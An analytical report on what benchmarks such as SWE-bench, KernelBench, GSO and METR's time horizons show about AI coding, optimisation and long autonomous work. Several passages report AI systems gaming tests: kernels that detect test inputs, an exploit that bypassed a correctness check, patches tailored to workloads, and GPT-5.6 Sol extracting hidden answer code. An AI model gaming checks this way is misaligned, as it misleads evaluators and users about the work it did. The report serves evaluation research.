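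Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a patch scores zero if it fails any criterion classed as a blocker. Otherwise it earns a weighted share of the points, and the task's score is the average of five runs. Suppose three of a model's patches earn 0.8 each and the other two fail a blocker. The average is 0.48, but this does not mean that a maintainer would merge 48% of the patches. Cognition also reports a pass rate, which comes closer to measuring how many a maintainer would merge. Models run in different harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, so the scores compare combinations of model and harness.

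Cognition says that FrontierCode wrongly accepts patches 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro does. This percentage does not show how often either benchmark wrongly accepts patches. If the rate for SWE-bench Pro were 20%, for example, the rate for FrontierCode would be 3.8%. The claim comes from a company that sells a coding agent, and outsiders cannot easily check it because the tasks are private. Keeping the tasks private also helps to keep them out of training data.

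FrontierCode's maintainers write their criteria in advance, and the grader applies them without asking the maintainers about each patch. A study like METR's could test whether this works by having maintainers review a sample of patches without seeing the grades, then comparing their verdicts with the grader's. METR's result for human fixes suggests agreement would be imperfect even with a very good grader.

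### What a supported claim would say

The four benchmarks support different claims, and each needs further evidence before it supports a claim about repairing bugs:

| Benchmark | What a high score supports | What a claim about bug repair would also need |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The system writes patches that pass the tests for known issues in 12 public Python projects | Similar results on bugs that the model has not seen, with fairer and more thorough tests |
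| SWE-bench Pro | The system makes larger changes to public repositories that pass the projects' tests | A separate score for bug fixes, without the broken tasks |
| DeepSWE | The system implements new, described behaviour in public repositories | Tasks in which the system has to find the cause of a fault |
| FrontierCode | The system's changes meet many of the criteria that maintainers wrote | A separate score for bug fixes, and a comparison with maintainers' own verdicts |

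A developer could make a stronger claim by naming the system and the standard: "With this harness and one attempt, the model repairs at least half of confirmed bugs in actively maintained Python projects, with patches that the maintainers would merge."

An evaluator could test the claim on 200 bugs that users reported after the model's training data ended, taken from as many projects as possible. Maintainers would review the model's patches alongside human ones without knowing which were which, and record separately whether each patch removed the bug and whether they would merge it. If they would merge 120 of the model's 200 patches, the rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 53% to 67% if the bugs are independent. That result would support the claim. If the whole interval lay below 50%, the developer would have to withdraw it, though a narrower claim that the model removes the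 bug could still hold.

The evaluator should also include some reports of bugs that do not exist or that the project has already fixed, and score them separately. The right response is to explain that nothing needs changing. A model that edits the code anyway might still meet the claim about confirmed bugs, but a project could not safely let it handle incoming reports unless someone checked them first.

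## What would show that a model can optimise software?

Unlike a bug fix, an optimisation should make a program use less time, memory or energy without changing what the program does. A developer who says that a model can optimise software is therefore claiming that the model can make a program do the same work with fewer resources, on the workloads that matter to users, through changes that the project can keep.

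Each part of this claim needs its own evidence. An evaluator has to check that the program still does the same work by comparing its results with the original's on varied inputs, including some the model has not seen. The evaluator also has to check that the program is faster by timing it repeatedly on controlled hardware against a version that a competent engineer would run. The timed inputs should resemble real use, and the gain should carry over to unseen workloads. Maintainers can judge whether the changes are worth keeping.

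### From one function to the whole program

Making one function much faster may hardly help users. If a function takes a share *p* of a program's running time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole program speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

By Amdahl's law, making a function ten times faster speeds up the whole program by a factor of only 1 / (0.95 + 0.005), or about 1.05, if that function takes 5% of the running time. A model that makes a function only 1.5 times faster helps more if the function takes 60% of the time, because the program then runs 1.25 times faster.

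Finding the right function to change is a large part of the skill. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-fficiency*, a benchmark of optimisation tasks, that over 68% of the speed-up experts achieved came from functions the models never edited. Even this benchmark gives the model a slow workload to start from. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* that engineers usually start earlier, by studying records of a running system to decide which slow operation is worth changing.

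### How an average can create the claim

Suppose a model leaves one program as it was and makes another 100 times faster. The speed-ups are 1 and 100, and three common averages give very different results:

- arithmetic mean: (1 + 100) / 2 = 50.5
- geometric mean: √(1 × 100) = 10
- harmonic mean: 2 / (1/1 + 1/100) ≈ 1.98

Suppose a model makes one program 100 times faster and leaves another unchanged. The harmonic mean of the two speed-ups is about 2, and the arithmetic mean is about 50. If each program used to take an hour, the pair now takes an hour and 36 seconds instead of two hours, so the harmonic mean is right for someone who runs both. But if the program that became faster used to take 99 hours and the other took one, the total falls from 100 hours to just under two, a speed-up of about 50. The right average depends on how much time users spend on each program. Reporting "50 times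 faster on average" without that information also hides that half of the programs gained nothing.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), an optimisation benchmark, uses the harmonic mean to combine speed-ups across the tests within a task, because a geometric mean can hide a large slowdown. The paper gives the example of speed-ups of 0.1 and 1,000, which have a geometric mean of 10 even though one test now takes ten times as long. Their harmonic mean is about 0.2.

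### Four benchmarks

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has models write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. Each kernel has to replace code written with PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks. GSO, SWE-fficiency and SWE-Perf (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) take their tasks from improvements that programmers made to public repositories.

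| Benchmark | Tasks and workloads | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | 250 tasks, from single operations to whole neural networks, with random inputs | The PyTorch version | Share of tasks with a correct kernel more than *p* times as fast, usually with *p* = 1 |
| GSO | 102 tasks from 10 codebases, with performance tests written by a language model | The expert's version | Share of tasks in which one attempt reaches at least 95% of the expert's speed-up |
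| SWE-Perf | 140 tasks from 9 repositories, timed on the projects' own unit tests | The original code, with the expert's gain for comparison | Average statistically supported reduction in running time |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 tasks from 9 repositories, with workloads that the researchers wrote by hand | The expert's version | Harmonic mean of the model's speed-up divided by the expert's |

On GSO, the best model succeeded on fewer than 5% of tasks in May 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page now lists 44% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40% for GPT-5.5. With 102 tasks, the gap between them is about four tasks, too few to rank the two models. The rise since 2025 is far too large to be chance, but the expert patches are public, so memorisation may explain part of it. Shetty and colleagues argue that a patch that runs much faster than the expert's shows more than memorisation. That is reasonable, but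 GSO gives full credit to patches that only match the expert's speed.

On SWE-Perf, the experts' patches cut running time by 10.85% on average. The best agent in the original tests, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cut it by 2.26%. On SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues report a best score of 0.225, for Claude Opus 4.5. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 0.348 for MiniMax M3, an unverified figure from the model's developer. All these results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

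### Does the faster program do the same work?

KernelBench checks each kernel on five random inputs. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard inputs contain only numbers between 0 and 1. One task is to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that detected the test input by its shape and returned it unchanged. Since the input had no negative numbers, the answer was correct, and the benchmark recorded a 374-fold speed-up. If 99 other kernels matched PyTorch's speed, this one result would raise the arithmetic mean speed-up to 4.7 but the geometric mean only to 1.06.

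Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that triple the input values, divide them by 100 or reverse their signs. They kept the input shapes the same because engineers legitimately write kernels for a single shape. The scores therefore support a claim about those shapes only.

A kernel can also use less precise arithmetic and still pass if the test allows large enough errors. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened KernelBench's numerical tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ to match production needs more closely. The acceptable error depends on the program's users, so a report should state the tolerance next to the speed-up.

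The best-known failure of such checks came in February 2025, when the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer. The system used language models to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, and Sakana claimed they ran 10 to 100 times faster than common PyTorch operations. Outside programmers reran the published kernels and found that one with a claimed speed-up of 150 times was about three times slower than PyTorch.

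Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check. The evaluation could therefore credit a kernel with a speed-up for work the kernel had not done. The company strengthened its checks and said it would revise its claims. Its researchers later built Robust-KBench, which *FastKernels* (2026) describes as a response to KernelBench's numerical instability and vulnerability to such exploits.

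### Faster than what?

A slow baseline makes ordinary code look impressive. Recent NVIDIA chips have special circuits for multiplying matrices, and PyTorch can use them through a slightly less precise number format, TF32. An engineer can turn this on with one line of code, but KernelBench's standard baseline leaves it off. A model that writes a kernel using these circuits therefore gets credit for a speed-up that any PyTorch user could get with that line.

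With TF32 turned on for the baseline and the hidden tests added, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88. On tasks that combine several operations, the new baseline lowered the speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests alone lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline then lowered it to 0.90. TF32 is the right baseline only for users who can accept its lower precision. For other users, the right comparison is between versions that both use full precision.

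None of the seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested beat the new baseline on average. An engineer could still benefit from the models' kernels by keeping only the fast ones. Suppose one kernel runs twice as fast as PyTorch and another runs at 0.4 times its speed. The geometric mean of the two speedups is 0.89, but an engineer who times both and keeps PyTorch for the second task gets a mean of 1.41. GPT-5.5 produced a faster kernel on about 53% of the tasks. It had five attempts at each task, and the researchers counted the fastest correct one, so the figure for a single attempt would probably be lower.

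A faster kernel can also use more memory. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% used more memory at their peak than PyTorch did, which could make them unusable on a chip whose memory is already nearly full.

KernelBench's workloads raise a similar problem. According to *FastKernels*, they draw on an earlier generation of neural networks, such as AlexNet and VGG. *FastKernels* instead compares new kernels with those in the software that companies use to run current models. Beating those kernels would be better evidence that a model can improve a production system.

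### Timing the same patch again

Running times vary even when the code stays the same, because programs compete for the processor and memory. When Ma and colleagues gave each test its own processor cores and a fixed amount of memory, speed-up ratios varied by less than 0.5% between runs. This shows that the measurements repeat well on one type of machine.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the experts' patches would still produce the required speedups on other machines. They replayed the patches for all 740 tasks in GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, and reapplied each benchmark's original rule for accepting a task. SWE-fficiency, for example, requires a gain of more than twice the standard deviation of the measurements.

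| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the original code in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

Passing all 12 replays is a strict standard. A task with a 95% chance of passing each one independently would pass them all only 54% of the time, so GSO's low figure doesn't mean that most of its optimisations are illusory. The median patch still cut running time by 54%.

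SWE-Perf has a more basic problem, which is that its expert patches typically made almost no difference to running time in the replays. The median change was 0.03%, while results for the same task typically varied by 1.4 percentage points. The benchmark's designers had run each test 20 times, removed outliers and kept only statistically significant gains of more than 5%, but Chen and colleagues suggest that existing unit tests may not put enough load on the code that the expert improved. A model can hardly show skill at optimisation on a task where the expert's patch makes no measurable difference.

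A timer can also measure the wrong thing. Shao and colleagues describe a test that used the same inputs for warm-up and measurement. An agent could store its answers during the warm-up, and the test would then time only the lookup.

### The same patches, two headlines

SWE-fficiency's scoring shows how much a summary can matter even when every measurement is sound. If the expert makes a workload five times faster and the model makes it 1.2 times faster, the model's ratio is 1.2 / 5 = 0.24. When a patch fails the correctness tests, the benchmark treats the code as unchanged, so the ratio is 1 divided by the expert's speed-up, with a minimum of 0.001. The score for *N* tasks with ratios *rᵢ* is

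*N* / (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*r*ₙ)

A task on which the model matches the expert adds 1 to the denominator. A task that the expert made 500 times faster adds 500 if the model fails it. Beating the expert tenfold adds 0.1, only 0.9 less than matching the expert.

Chen and colleagues examined eight models' submissions and found that the ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the denominator. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with a ratio of 0.00134 accounted for about a third of the denominator. Without that task, the model's score would rise from 0.225 to about 0.34.

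Claude Opus 4.6 has an official score of only 0.155, but it beat the expert's patch on 258 of the 498 tasks, and its median ratio was 1.006. If every workload took one second with the expert's patch, the whole set would take about eight minutes with the experts' patches and 53 minutes with the model's, so the official score matters to someone who depends on all of these workloads. The median is more useful to someone who has one typical slow workload and can reject a bad patch.

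The choice also affects rankings. GPT-5 came second of the eight models on SWE-fficiency and seventh on GSO. When Chen and colleagues limited how much one bad task could affect a model's SWE-fficiency score, six of the eight changed rank. They do not recommend their limit as the correct one, and no limit would suit every user.

On 384 of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that had passed every replay, at least one of ten submissions matched or beat the expert. This is evidence of what a team could achieve by timing ten patches for each task and keeping the best, but no single model did this well.

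### Gains on other workloads

A patch can be fast because it is tailored to the test inputs. According to Epoch AI's *GSO* page, agents are told to make general improvements and not to optimise only for the inputs in the example script, but they often ignore this instruction. Shetty and Jain (2025) describe a detector in which GPT-5 compares a model's patch with the expert's several times and takes a majority vote. On average, it flagged 30% of a model's solutions as attempts to game the benchmark, and 18% of solutions were flagged but still passed the correctness tests.

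These percentages depend on GPT-5's judgement, although Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by checking hundreds of its findings by hand. The effect on GSO scores is smaller, because many of these patches do not reach 95% of the expert's speed-up. GSO's leaderboard now shows a second score that penalises the detected cases.

Some of these methods are legitimate elsewhere. Storing results for reuse, for example, is a standard optimisation that helps when users often repeat the same request. If the benchmark repeats an input that users would not, the speedup appears only in the test. An evaluator can check for this by timing the patch on records of real use, or at least on new inputs of different sizes and types.

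Ma and colleagues found that models wrote some patches for the exact array shapes in the test workload. One patch made a data-processing function return its input unchanged, which passed the timing workload but broke other uses of the function. Others replaced a library function for the entire program or cached results between calls. Experts more often made local changes that reduced the work for every input. As with bug fixes, an evaluator would need maintainers to review the patches. Timing the workload again after several later releases would show whether the gain had lasted.

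### Does faster training code mean faster research?

Anthropic tracks its own models' ability to optimise software by having them speed up code that trains a small AI model. *When AI builds itself*, published by the company in June 2026, reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, finds no sustained doubling of the research progress attributable to AI, so the rise on this task may not reflect a similar acceleration in AI research.

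Both findings can be true. The 52-fold speed-up is evidence that a model can greatly speed up this code from this starting point. If engineers had already made the starting code ten times faster, the same final program would count as a speed-up of only 5.2. Engineers have probably worked much more on the code for Anthropic's largest training runs than on the starting code in a test, so it may have less room for improvement.

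Even if the gain carried over fully, Amdahl's law would limit its effect. Suppose researchers spend 30% of a project waiting for training runs and the rest on work such as choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results. Making the runs 3 times faster would speed up the project by 1.25 times, and making them 52 times faster would speed it up by 1.42 times. A 52-fold gain would double the project's speed only if waiting for runs took up about 51% of the original time.

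This calculation is only an illustration. Researchers might use faster code to run more experiments instead of finishing sooner, and AI can speed up other parts of their work too. The system card's finding is compatible with a smaller acceleration, such as 1.4 times, so it does not show that AI has had no effect on research. That effect is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how much progress the same researchers would have made without AI.

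To connect the training-code result to research progress, Anthropic would have to show that its teams adopted such optimisations in their real training code, measure the time or computing power saved, and find out whether researchers used the savings to get more useful results.

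## What would show that a model can work alone for hours?

"Working for hours" can mean that a task would take a skilled person hours, that the model runs for hours, or that it needs no human help for hours. If an agent takes 40 minutes to finish a job that would take a programmer eight hours, and the programmer has to correct it three times along the way, it has worked for hours only in the first sense.

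The best-known figures are METR's "time horizons", which measure tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with an eight-hour horizon doesn't usually run for eight hours. The agents get no human help during a run, but they have little reason to ask for any because the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified.

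Running time is weak evidence of ability, since an agent can run for hours while stuck or spend days on many small jobs. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because people could easily divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

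### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the human time of tasks that a model completes half the time. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours count as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours.
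2. An agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's human time.
4. The task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80% are the agent's 50% and 80% horizons.

METR (2026) uses a logistic curve, which with logarithms to base 2 is

*P* = *σ*(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

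where *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *σ* is the S-shaped function from item response theory (section 2). The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

On the original suite of 170 tasks, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. Because *σ*(*z*) is 0.8 when *z* = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, the slope is

*β* = 1.386 / log₂(289 / 27) = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41 per doubling

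A task four times as long as the 50% horizon takes a person about 19 hours. It is two doublings above the horizon, so the predicted success rate is *σ*(−2 × 0.41), or about 31%. For a one-hour task, the predicted rate is about 71%. A model with a horizon of almost five hours may therefore complete some longer tasks and still be too unreliable to trust with shorter ones.

### What a 50% success rate means

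Like an average score (section 1), a 50% success rate does not show whether a model always passes half of the tasks or passes each task half the time. In METR's data on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Letting it retry many times would still not complete much more than two thirds of these tasks.

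*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that, across 26 models, repeated runs of a model on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A customer therefore needs to know which tasks a model can do, and the time horizon does not identify them.

The 50% horizon also doesn't determine the success rate at other task lengths. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler account, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. The predicted success rate is then *P* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*), where *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50% horizon. With the same 289-minute horizon, predicted success on the 19-hour task is 6% instead of 31%, and the 80% horizon is 93 minutes instead of 27. Only good data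 on both short and long tasks can show which curve is more accurate.

Some work needs much higher reliability. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says that some tasks are not worth automating if the success rate is below 98%. The logistic curve for Claude Opus 4.5 reaches 98% at about 22 seconds, but that figure does not count as a measurement. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

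### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. No task is longer than 30 hours.

The results are imprecise because there are so few long tasks. The original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. On the new suite, the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from just under 3 hours to about 12 hours.

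A model's measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time measured since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It has no rigid rule for selecting tasks, so it is hard to say which population of tasks a horizon describes.

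A handful of tasks can change the result for a leading model. When METR left out the tasks whose statements and solutions are public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from leaving out a few research engineering tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR considers the scores legitimate. But a company whose work is nothing like those tasks would have reason to prefer the lower figure.

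The human times are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its own estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, since they are the longest partly because of errors in that direction. One simulation suggests that correcting for this would lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%. METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain and cannot rule out any reduction between zero and 60% for the leading models.

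METR measures a task's length by how long it takes professionals who come to it with little background, and it compares these professionals to new hires or freelancers. Suppose a newcomer would need eight hours to fix a fault that the project's maintainer could fix in two. An agent that fixes it has done an eight-hour task by METR's measure but has saved the maintainer at most two hours. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and counting them would increase its estimates of task length.

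### How the curve changes the result

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve relating a model's success rate to task length. The old method penalised steep curves, so success appeared to fall more gradually than it did. This inflated the strongest models' 50% horizons, the task lengths at which they are predicted to succeed half the time, because most tasks in the suite are shorter than those horizons and a curve that falls too gradually from them reaches 50% at too long a task length. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

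Comparing models by their 50% horizons alone can favor the worse one. In another experiment, METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This better, hypothetical model had a 50% horizon of nine hours, down from the real model's 12, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The real model's 50% horizon was longer because a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower and move the 50% point to longer tasks.

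METR tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. These changes mostly stay within the published intervals, which are very wide.

Nguyen and Fithian used a flexible curve instead of a straight line to relate a task's difficulty for models to the time it takes humans. They found that tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for models. Raising a model's horizon from three to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Their method predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight-line version did, mainly for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. They warn that if METR adds longer tasks, the curve could have new flat or steep stretches.

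This is evidence about whether human time is a good scale for difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian assume but do not test that METR's tasks represent real work.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

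| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The same runs can give very different results depending on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rate is above 50%, so the model's time horizon could be longer than these tasks only if cheating counts as success.

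Each scoring rule measures a different construct. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model completes work within the rules, which combines ability with conduct, while counting it as success measures how well the model obtains a pass. Excluding attempts that involve cheating is meant to measure ability alone, but it assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. That assumption is doubtful if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck. Excluding these attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

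METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, is right for a claim that a model can work alone. A firm that leaves an agent unsupervised for a day needs it to do the job it was given, and a forged result may be worse than none. The rule can still understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. METR could check this by closing the loopholes and running those tasks again. METR also thinks that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the 11.3-hour figure partly reflects those choices.

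METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The last model METR added to its chart was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026, with a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian still described the chart as ending there in October, so it has no value for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

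### Passing the tests and finishing the job

METR's tasks must be ones that a program can grade. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined what this requirement leaves out. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues that had taken maintainers of two large open-source projects an average of 1.3 hours. It passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points).

METR's staff then read the agent's patches for 15 of the issues and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time that the original work had taken.

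The 38% pass rate gives some support to METR's time horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's own tasks, and it did roughly as well on real issues of similar length when a program graded its work. Its work fell short on requirements that the program did not check. A horizon based on automatic grading may therefore apply to the core of a programmer's task but not to the finished job.

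The sample is too small to show how large the difference is. None in four is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 49%, so the result doesn't conflict with METR's later study, in which maintainers would have merged roughly half of the patches that passed (section 7). METR made the repair estimates itself, without the maintainers, and calls them very rough. The two projects also have unusually high standards, and the harness was basic. Newer models may well write better documentation and tests, but someone would have to repeat the comparison to find out.

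### Six days of research without help

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested long work that no program can grade. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished and their findings were not yet public, so the agent could not look them up. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who had submitted the papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

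The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They spent less than half of their budget for model use.

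The agents sent drafts to other AI systems for dozens of rounds of review, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. Many of the criticisms matched what the human reviewers later wrote, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the existing results. They also broke explicit rules, such as the limit on the paper's length. This is good evidence that an agent can run for days, and even receive accurate criticism, without using the time well.

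Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all of the same failures. This makes it less likely that the original harness caused them.

The evidence covers only two research questions. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Bias alone is unlikely to explain scores this low, but acceptance at NeurIPS is a severe standard for six days' work, since the original authors had spent months on their papers. A comparison with researchers given the same six days and budget would show whether the agents failed because they can't sustain long work or because they had too little time.

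### Eleven days with a supervisor

The strongest recent example of a large job is the rewriting of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Claude agents finished in 11 days, and Sumner thinks a small team would have needed a full year.

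The agents did not work alone. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the common patterns in the code, then read the resulting guides. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began overwriting each other's work, so he changed their instructions. When the work then went too slowly, he divided it among four copies of the project with 16 agents each. He monitored the output for most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong, he had Claude change the process.

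The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how AI agents rewrote Bun in Rust. The agents translated the code in about two days, but none of it compiled. They needed about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 compiler errors, and then had to make Bun's tests pass.

There is some outside evidence that the new version of Bun works. Sumner, whose team belongs to Anthropic, says that the company's coding tool, Claude Code, has used it since June and that barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found a version of Bun newer than any official release in his own copy of Claude Code, which fits Sumner's account but doesn't show how many faults the new code has.

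The port therefore shows that agents with a skilled supervisor can complete a very large translation. It does not establish a success rate, because it is a single project that Sumner chose to write about, and teams whose attempts failed may have published nothing. It also does not show that Claude Fable 5 has a one-year time horizon, since much of the translation could be divided among agents working in parallel.

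The job also suited the agents unusually well. The old program defined what the new one should do, and a test suite with about a million checks worked on both versions. The agents in the research experiment had no such standard, so they had to judge for themselves whether they had answered the question. That may explain why one project succeeded and the other two failed, but the projects also differed in model and in supervision, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

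### Critics and METR's replies

*How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were between one and four hours long, the range where the best models of 2025 fell. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could raise its models' measured time horizon by training on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to. One of METR's authors replied to a similar criticism in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The reply said that they had made about as few tasks as would give acceptable margins of error, because good tasks are hard to produce. The problem remains, and METR now says that its lack of long tasks is becoming a difficulty.

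The LessWrong post also suggests that the horizon may add little information beyond ordinary accuracy. Nguyen and Fithian's results partly support this. They calculated a general ability score for each model without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons (*R*² = 0.996). METR's method may therefore measure a general ability to do the tasks in its suite and express it in hours. The hours make the result easier to understand, but they also make it easy to read the result as a guarantee of how long a model can work.

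METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than any one model's horizon. If every estimated horizon were twice its true value, the growth rate would be the same, and the date at which models reach a given horizon would move by only one doubling time. METR's estimates cover several orders of magnitude, so moderate errors have little effect on the long-run trend. But an error that grows with task length would change the trend. Most of the longest tasks have no measured human times, and METR's Tom Cunningham has warned that a consistent mistake in estimating those times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

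This defence is persuasive for the claim that models have become much better at software tasks over several years, but not for the claim that a particular model can be left alone for a day. Extending the trend calls for the same caution. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses METR's data to project when horizons will reach a working week or year, and notes that its margins of error leave out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks.

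METR accepts that horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. When it applied the method to tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A model with a five-hour horizon on software tasks would have a horizon of about three to eight minutes on these tasks. METR also reports that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with how often a model succeeded, so human effort may not predict success there at all.

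*The Automated Understudy*, from the newsletter Notes from the Circus, makes a broader objection. It takes GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons as one sign of a deeper problem and argues that benchmarks measure only how closely a machine reproduces previously recorded human judgements. This fits a translation test that compares a model's sentences with a person's, but it is less convincing for tasks in which a program has to run correctly or quickly, since models have sometimes written faster code than the experts did (section 8). People still decide what such a test rewards, so the objection is a good reason to ask whether they chose well.

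### Evidence for a claim about eight hours

A developer could state the claim this way: "With this harness and no human help after the first instructions, the model completes at least half of the software jobs that take an experienced engineer about eight hours, to a standard that the people who need the work accept."

An evaluator might test the model on 100 such jobs from many organisations. The jobs should include work that METR's suite mostly lacks, such as tracing a fault through an unfamiliar system, changing a design when the requirements conflict, or deciding that a request is a bad idea. Having four engineers do each job would take 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of one person's work. It would take less time to use jobs that engineers have recently finished and timed, as long as neither the jobs nor the solutions are public.

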